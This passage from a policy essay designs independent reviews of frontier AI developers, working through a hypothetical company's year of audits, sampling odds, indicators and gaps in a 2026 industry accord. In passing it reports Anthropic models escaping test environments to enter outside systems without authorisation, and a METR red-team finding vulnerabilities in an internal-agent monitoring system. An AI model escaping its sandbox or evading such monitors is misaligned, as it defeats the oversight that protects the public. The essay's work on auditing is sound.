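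### Whether voluntary review leads to law or delays it

Supporters of voluntary schemes can point out that developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023 and California required them two years later. Gallagher explains that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on the industry's existing approach, partly because they could not have passed anything otherwise. Voluntary schemes also let people find out which tests work before a legislature requires them. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball's argument that the lack of detailed technical rules in California's SB 53 may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards.

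In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the September accord a positive step in many ways. He sees it as a path to a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. Someone who hopes self-regulation will make most legislation unnecessary would see delaying legislation as a point in the accord's favour.

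Gallagher warns that because the laws grew out of the companies' frameworks, the companies still decide what the frameworks say and mostly check their own compliance. She points out that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. If Congress agreed, voluntary promises could replace those laws.

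The Future of Life Institute adds that companies' positions on legislation often don't match the concern about safety they express publicly. In December 2025 it asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state safety rules. A company that opposes a bill can cite a voluntary review as proof that the bill is unnecessary, even if the review has barely started.

On the evidence so far, voluntary promises have strongly shaped the content of legislation in California, New York and Europe, but have not stopped it. Better promises could therefore lead to better laws, while vague ones could lead to laws that are easy to satisfy. Gallagher would have someone other than the companies do the drafting. In American accounting, an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it, so companies don't write the rules that auditors check them against.

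The drafters of a voluntary scheme could also make it harder to use as an excuse for delaying legislation. They could agree from the start that the reviewers will send legislators every finding and grade, including those on promises that companies broke, weakened or refused to let anyone check. They could also require companies to agree not to cite their membership as an argument against a bill. If a company rejected that condition, legislators would have some evidence that it wanted to join in order to head off regulation.

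## Running the review for one year and judging whether it worked

Anyone setting up a review of AI developers can build it from seven design features. States and industries have tried six, and disputes over rewritten AI promises suggest a seventh, rules for amending a promise. The evidence for the seven features is very uneven.

| Feature | Evidence that it helps | Carries over to AI developers? | What could stop it |
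|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated review cycles | Moderate: several reviews went with less abuse, one review did little | Yes, if a cycle takes months | A company leaves before the second cycle |
| Shadow reports | Weak: reviewers rely on them, but their separate effect is unknown | Partly | Outsiders see little, and staff fear for their jobs |
| Expert panels | Weak: most evidence of their impact comes from their own records | Yes | Too few experts without ties to a developer |
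| Reviewers whom the reviewed neither choose nor pay | Strong for true reports, weaker for conduct | Yes | Companies want to choose, and no common fund exists |
| Complaint channels | Weak to moderate: governments complied with 19 to 39 percent of adverse decisions | Yes, since staff know the most | Retaliation and slow decisions |
| Published follow-up | Weak: a few good cases, no test of follow-up alone | Yes, and it costs little | Nobody outside reacts |
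| Amendment rules | None yet | Yes, recent AI disputes prompted them | Companies want to stay free to change course |

Nobody has tested the seven together. The best evidence, from the pollution audits in Gujarat, is about whether reports are true. The evidence on whether people keep their promises is weaker, and there is almost none on how to stop them from weakening a promise. Many of the better results also come from places where an authority could impose penalties, so we should expect smaller effects from a scheme without them.

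### How companies differ from states

A review of an AI developer has to reach findings in weeks because the model under review may be out of date within months. Reviewers therefore have less time to check their findings than a UN committee, which can take four years over a complaint about a prison because the prison will still exist when the committee finishes.

Evidence is also harder to get than in reviews of torture, where victims, their families and their lawyers can write shadow reports. Perhaps only a dozen employees can tell that a company skipped a test, so a review of a company depends much more on access and on staff who are willing to talk.

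A developer that delays a model can lose customers to a rival within weeks, whereas a government does not lose export markets when its police stop beating prisoners. The developer will therefore want to know whether reviewers are treating its rival as strictly. Reviewing all the large developers on the same dates, with the same questions, would help, but it makes the effect of the review harder to measure.

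Very few companies are involved. A small staff can therefore cover the whole industry, which makes a review affordable, but researchers have almost nothing to compare. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that governance could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, since only a few could train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. The estimate of how many companies could train these models has held up better than the estimate of how often they could do so.

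Companies can also leave more easily than states can. A state that quits the torture convention has to give a year's notice, and afterwards it still has to deal with its neighbours and honour its other treaties. A developer could leave a voluntary scheme without notice on the day an adverse finding is due. The membership agreement should therefore require six months' notice and let the reviewers finish and publish any review they have begun. A company could still break that agreement, but it would have to do so publicly.

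### Choosing what to check

Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, has made 20 checkable commitments. A five-person panel reviews Larkfield twice a year and has ten person-weeks for each review. If one check takes one person a week, including the interviews, checking all 20 would take twice the time available. The panel could do eight checks and have two person-weeks left to write the report.

Suppose Larkfield has broken three of the 20, and the panel picks commitments to check at random. The chance of finding at least one breach is

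> P = 1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where N is the number of commitments, k the number broken and n the number checked. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four checks, there are 4,845 possible selections, and 2,380 of them contain only commitments that Larkfield kept. The panel therefore misses all three breaches with probability 2,380 ÷ 4,845 = 0.49 and finds at least one with probability 0.51. With eight checks, the chance rises to 0.81, and with twelve it reaches 0.95. Each extra check adds less than the one before.

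These figures assume that a reviewer who looks at a broken commitment always recognises the breach. If reviewers recognise only four in five, the chance of finding a breach is about 0.42 with four checks and 0.70 with eight. A single breach is also much harder to find than one of three. If Larkfield has broken only its promise to test models for help with biological weapons, eight random checks have a 0.40 chance of including that promise.

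Missing that breach could be far worse than missing a late blog post, so the panel should check the most serious commitments at every review. Larkfield's panel names four: running the biological weapons test, protecting model weights, monitoring models that staff use internally, and holding back any model that crosses a threshold. It then draws four more at random from the other 16.

If all three breaches are among the other 16 commitments, this mix's four random checks find at least one with probability 0.61, compared with 0.81 if the panel had drawn all eight at random from the full list. But the mix ensures that the panel checks every grave commitment. The random checks are still needed because, if the panel checked only the grave commitments, Larkfield would know which 16 it could safely neglect.

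### Larkfield's year

In November, Larkfield and the panel agree on the exact wording of the 20 commitments and publish a dated copy. Campaigners, customers and staff have until 1 December to send shadow reports. The panel reads them and sends Larkfield ten questions before Christmas.

Larkfield's head of safety files the report on 15 January. It covers July to December, answers the ten questions and has one row for each commitment. Larkfield says it kept all 20. The panel's chair draws the four random commitments only after this filing. If she had drawn them earlier, Larkfield could have tidied up four sets of logs and ignored the rest.

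On 18 January the panel asks for the records behind all eight commitments and gives Larkfield two weeks to supply them. Larkfield hands over everything except a contractor's report on how it guards its model weights, and offers a summary of that report instead. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a developer give evaluators any further information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it share that reason. Larkfield says the contractor's report describes weaknesses it has not yet fixed. The panel accepts this for now, but adds the refusal to a list it will publish.

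The panel works in Larkfield's offices from 8 to 12 February and picks twelve employees to interview without their managers. One of the commitments drawn at random is to fix serious security flaws within 30 days. An engineer mentions a slow repair, and the panel finds from the logs that it took 71 days. Larkfield has therefore broken the commitment and filed a false report about it, perhaps because nobody checked before filling in the row.

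A panel short of time might ask AI agents to read the logs. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research had to rely heavily on agents when they investigated the Hugging Face hack. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators had six days on site at OpenAI, could not query the model involved, and delegated substantial analysis to agents that were often unreliable. Larkfield's panel can use agents to find suspicious entries, but a person should read every record behind an adverse finding.

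On 2 March, in the middle of the review, Larkfield releases a model called Lark 5 and publishes the required one-page table the same morning. According to the table, Larkfield ran the biological weapons test on the released version on 11 February, and the score was below the threshold. The chair confirms that the table is complete and that nothing in it looks odd. Nobody was responsible for even this limited check when Google updated Deep Think. As Gallagher notes, no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model is released.

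The table is wrong. On 9 March, an engineer complains through a campaign group that Larkfield kept training Lark 5 after the test, and that the version it released dates from 24 February. The scheme's complaints staff accept the case by 16 March. They ask for every test log from the quarter so that the request does not identify the engineer. Larkfield replies on 6 April that the later training changed only the model's tone.

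The panel sends Larkfield its draft report on 15 March. The panel has found that Larkfield kept seven of the eight commitments and broke the one on security repairs. Larkfield has two weeks to reply. It corrects a date and asks the panel to remove a description of the security flaw because a thief could use it. The panel agrees to both. Larkfield also asks the panel to cut the figure of 71 days, because it fixed the other eleven flaws on time. The panel keeps the figure but prints Larkfield's explanation next to it.

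The report comes out on 12 April, with Larkfield's reply and the list of refused requests. It recommends that by 30 June Larkfield give one named person the authority to delay other work until staff have fixed a serious flaw, and publish how long each repair takes.

On 6 May the complaints staff publish their own finding that Larkfield broke its promise to test every version it releases and that its table was false. They tell Larkfield to run the missing test within 14 days and to freeze every future model before testing it. Larkfield publishes the result on 19 May, and the score is well below the threshold. Lark 5 was probably harmless, but the finding stands because Larkfield had promised to test the model before anyone could know whether it was harmless. Without the complaint, the panel would not have examined this log until August.

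Larkfield files its second report on 15 July, and the panel starts again with a new draw. The panel also grades Larkfield's response to the first set of findings. Larkfield gets a B on security repairs because it has named someone to oversee them but publishes the repair times only from May onwards. It gets an A for its response to the missing test.

Five days later, Larkfield gives notice that from 19 August it will test "every major release" instead of every new or updated model. It says repeating the test after trivial changes wastes its specialists' time. That may be true, but the change would also permit what Larkfield did with Lark 5, and it contradicts the instruction to freeze and test each model. The panel gives it an E for that instruction and records the commitment as weakened.

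Larkfield broke a third promise, to have an outside firm check its staff vetting once a year. Neither draw picked it, and nobody complained. Any one of the 16 lesser commitments has a 56 percent chance of not being picked in either draw (0.75 × 0.75), so a year of competent review can easily miss a broken promise like this one.

### A faster schedule

Charnock and colleagues would consider Larkfield's review too slow. They want embedded assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and they regard periodic reviews as an interim measure. They are concerned with how developers use AI internally, where problems can appear between visits. An assessor working at Larkfield in February might have noticed the untested version before the launch.

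But placing two resident assessors at each of nine developers would take 18 full-time people, compared with about four for the half-yearly panels. Resident assessors may also become friendly with the staff they see every day. A reasonable compromise would assign residents to the monitoring of internal models, where events move fastest, and leave the other commitments to the panel. Both residents and panel members could also carry out unannounced assessments, another option that Charnock and colleagues list. Larkfield would keep better records if the panel could ask for any log at two days' notice.

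Short visits can still be productive. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Three weeks is less than a third of the time Larkfield's panel has for each review.

### Measuring a change in conduct

Everyone will have an opinion on whether Larkfield's review worked. To stop people from choosing whichever figures suit them, the panel publishes its indicators in November, before it has any results. It also examines the previous year's logs in the same way, to provide a baseline. These are its invented results:

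| Indicator | Year before | Review year |
|---|---|---|
| New or updated models tested as the November text requires | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Median days to fix a serious security flaw | 26 | 19 |
| Breaches found by the panel's checks | 3 | 1 |
| Breaches found through complaints | No channel | 1 |
| Commitments weakened | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows measure conduct, and both improved. Disclosure alone would be a weaker measure, because developers can publish more without testing more. Larkfield published almost nothing the year before and two long reports in the review year, so it would have looked even better if the panel had measured only disclosure.

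The panel counts breaches and weakened commitments separately because a company under closer scrutiny may rewrite a promise instead of breaking it, as in the three-option model. If the panel judged Larkfield by the new wording next year, it might find that all six models complied, because Larkfield had classified three of them as minor. The first indicator therefore refers to the November text, and the panel should keep using that text after Larkfield changes it.

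Complaints need their own row because a new complaints channel will increase a company's known breaches even if its conduct stays the same. Incident counts have the same weakness. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. A rival that has disclosed none may have better controls, or it may not have looked. The counts are informative only when reviewers have searched each company's logs equally hard.

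Even good indicators cannot show that the review caused the improvement. Larkfield might have tested more models because a customer insisted on it, or because the Hugging Face hack frightened its board. The law is changing too. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois measure, SB 315, that requires large developers to have a third party audit their compliance every year. If such audits begin around the same time as the review, nobody will be able to separate their effects at a single company.

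### What nine companies can prove

Adding companies makes it only slightly easier to rule out luck. If each company were equally likely to get better or worse by chance, at least five of the six signers of the Joint Commitment would improve 11 percent of the time (7 ÷ 64). With nine companies, at least seven would improve 9 percent of the time (46 ÷ 512). Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 percent.

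In practice, the problem is worse because the companies do not act independently. They hire from one another, read about the same incidents and face the same new laws. If all nine improved in the month after a frightening hack, the hack would be the obvious explanation. Even the torture study, which covered 154 countries, could not fully rule out a selection effect.

*Staggered starts* would provide better evidence. Three of the nine developers, chosen by lot, would begin in January, three in July and three the following January. If each group improves soon after its own start, while the groups still waiting do not, a single hack or law cannot easily explain the pattern. There are 1,680 ways to assign three developers to each date, and an analyst can count how many fit the timing of the improvements as well as the real assignment does. If fewer than one in twenty do, luck is an unlikely explanation.

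Staggering the reviews has drawbacks. Companies that are waiting may improve because they know the reviewers are coming or because they have read about a rival's breach, and either would make the review look less effective than it was. It would also be hard to defend leaving a careless developer unreviewed for a year to produce a cleaner study. One solution is to have every company publish release tables and accept complaints from the first day, and to stagger only the panel's visits, though the study would then measure only what the visits add.

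The random draw allows another comparison with almost no extra work. After a few rounds, analysts can compare how often companies keep commitments after the panel has checked them with how often they keep similar commitments that have not yet been drawn. Because chance decides what gets checked, careful companies cannot bias the result by volunteering their best promises. But if a visit makes staff more careful about everything, this comparison will miss that benefit.

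After one year, a fair evaluation could probably show whether conduct changed at each company, but it would reveal much less about why. The torture study found little effect from a single review, so disappointing results after the first year would be weak grounds for closing the scheme.

### Signs that the scheme is failing

The panel can agree at the start on some signs of failure that do not require statistics, such as a perfect score. If Larkfield passes every check for two years, it may be excellent, but its promises may also be too easy to keep, or the reviewers may be seeing only what Larkfield wants them to see. To find out, a second team could repeat one in five of the checks, as the researchers did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

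Late reports are another sign. A developer dealing with a serious incident might reasonably ask for two more weeks, but one that is late every time has probably learned that lateness has no consequences. The scheme should publish every filing date so that anyone can see the pattern.

Companies can also drop commitments. The panel should compare each company's current commitments with the November list, because a company that has dropped three of its 20 can truthfully announce that it keeps all 17 that remain. Merging two commitments into a vaguer one has a similar effect and is harder to spot.

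A change of reviewer is suspicious when it follows a critical report. Reviewers also leave for ordinary reasons, so a departing reviewer should be free to say publicly why they left. If a company objects to every candidate who has criticised it before, that is just as bad as dismissing a critical reviewer.

The last sign is that several developers leave findings unanswered and lose no customers, staff or contracts. The review has then stopped putting pressure on them, however good its reports are. The founders should decide beforehand how to respond to these signs. They could, for example, commission an outside inquiry if two of them appear in the same year, and close the scheme after three years unless a published evaluation supports keeping it. Closing it would lose some information, but if a failed review stays open, its members can still claim to be under scrutiny when they no longer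 are.

### Testing the Joint Commitment

The six companies that signed the Joint Commitment must hire their auditors by the end of December 2026, so now is a good time to test the seven features against the commitment's published terms.

| Feature | What the terms provide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated review cycles | Independent assessments, with no interval between them | Missing |
| Shadow reports | Nothing | Missing |
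| Expert panels | An external auditor or evaluator, with no stated qualifications | Partly there |
| Reviewers whom the reviewed neither choose nor pay | Each company hires its own | Missing |
| Complaint channels | Nothing | Missing |
| Published follow-up | The internal team and a board committee must see that staff fix problems, but nobody has to publish anything | Partly there |
| Amendment rules | Nothing on notice, comparison or reasons | Missing |

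None of the seven features is fully present. In fairness, the signers put together only a short text, and at least two of them, Mark Zuckerberg (Duball) and Dario Amodei (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), called it a start. The text's duty to fix problems is also stronger than anything in the Seoul commitments. A board committee that took this duty seriously could do a lot of good without telling anyone.

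But secrecy defeats one of the accord's own purposes, because customers and the public cannot draw much confidence from an audit they never see. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which gives the fullest account of the text, the four layers of control will give each company, its customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended.

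The missing complaint channel may matter just as much. On the day the companies signed, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face hack. Duball adds that, according to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. The accord would have given those employees an internal team to talk to, but no way to complain outside the company if that team had ignored them too.

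The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and best practices. The meetings could produce the common definitions reviewers need, or they could lower the standards a little each time. Without a published comparison of the old and new versions, outsiders could not tell which had happened.

Very different audits would satisfy the accord's loose requirement for an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to private information. It proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that would hold up even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. Each of the six should at least announce which level it is paying for.

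The government is unlikely to fill these gaps through enforcement. The White House task force that agreed the deadlines has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). In October its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. That would be useful in emergencies, but skipping a test is not an emergency, and the public would not learn of problems from warnings sent to the government.

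The task force gave itself 120 days from that meeting, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It has a working group on the accord and may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Either the working group or the industry body could add the missing features. All six signers have the same deadlines, so it is too late to stagger the start, but they could still have someone record how each of them behaved before its auditor arrived.

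A signer does not have to wait for the others. Each company must announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December. In the same document, it could name its auditor, say how long the appointment lasts, set a date for the first public report and promise 30 days' notice before weakening any of its commitments. None of this would reveal a trade secret, and on 1 January anyone could read the six roadmaps and see which companies had included these details.
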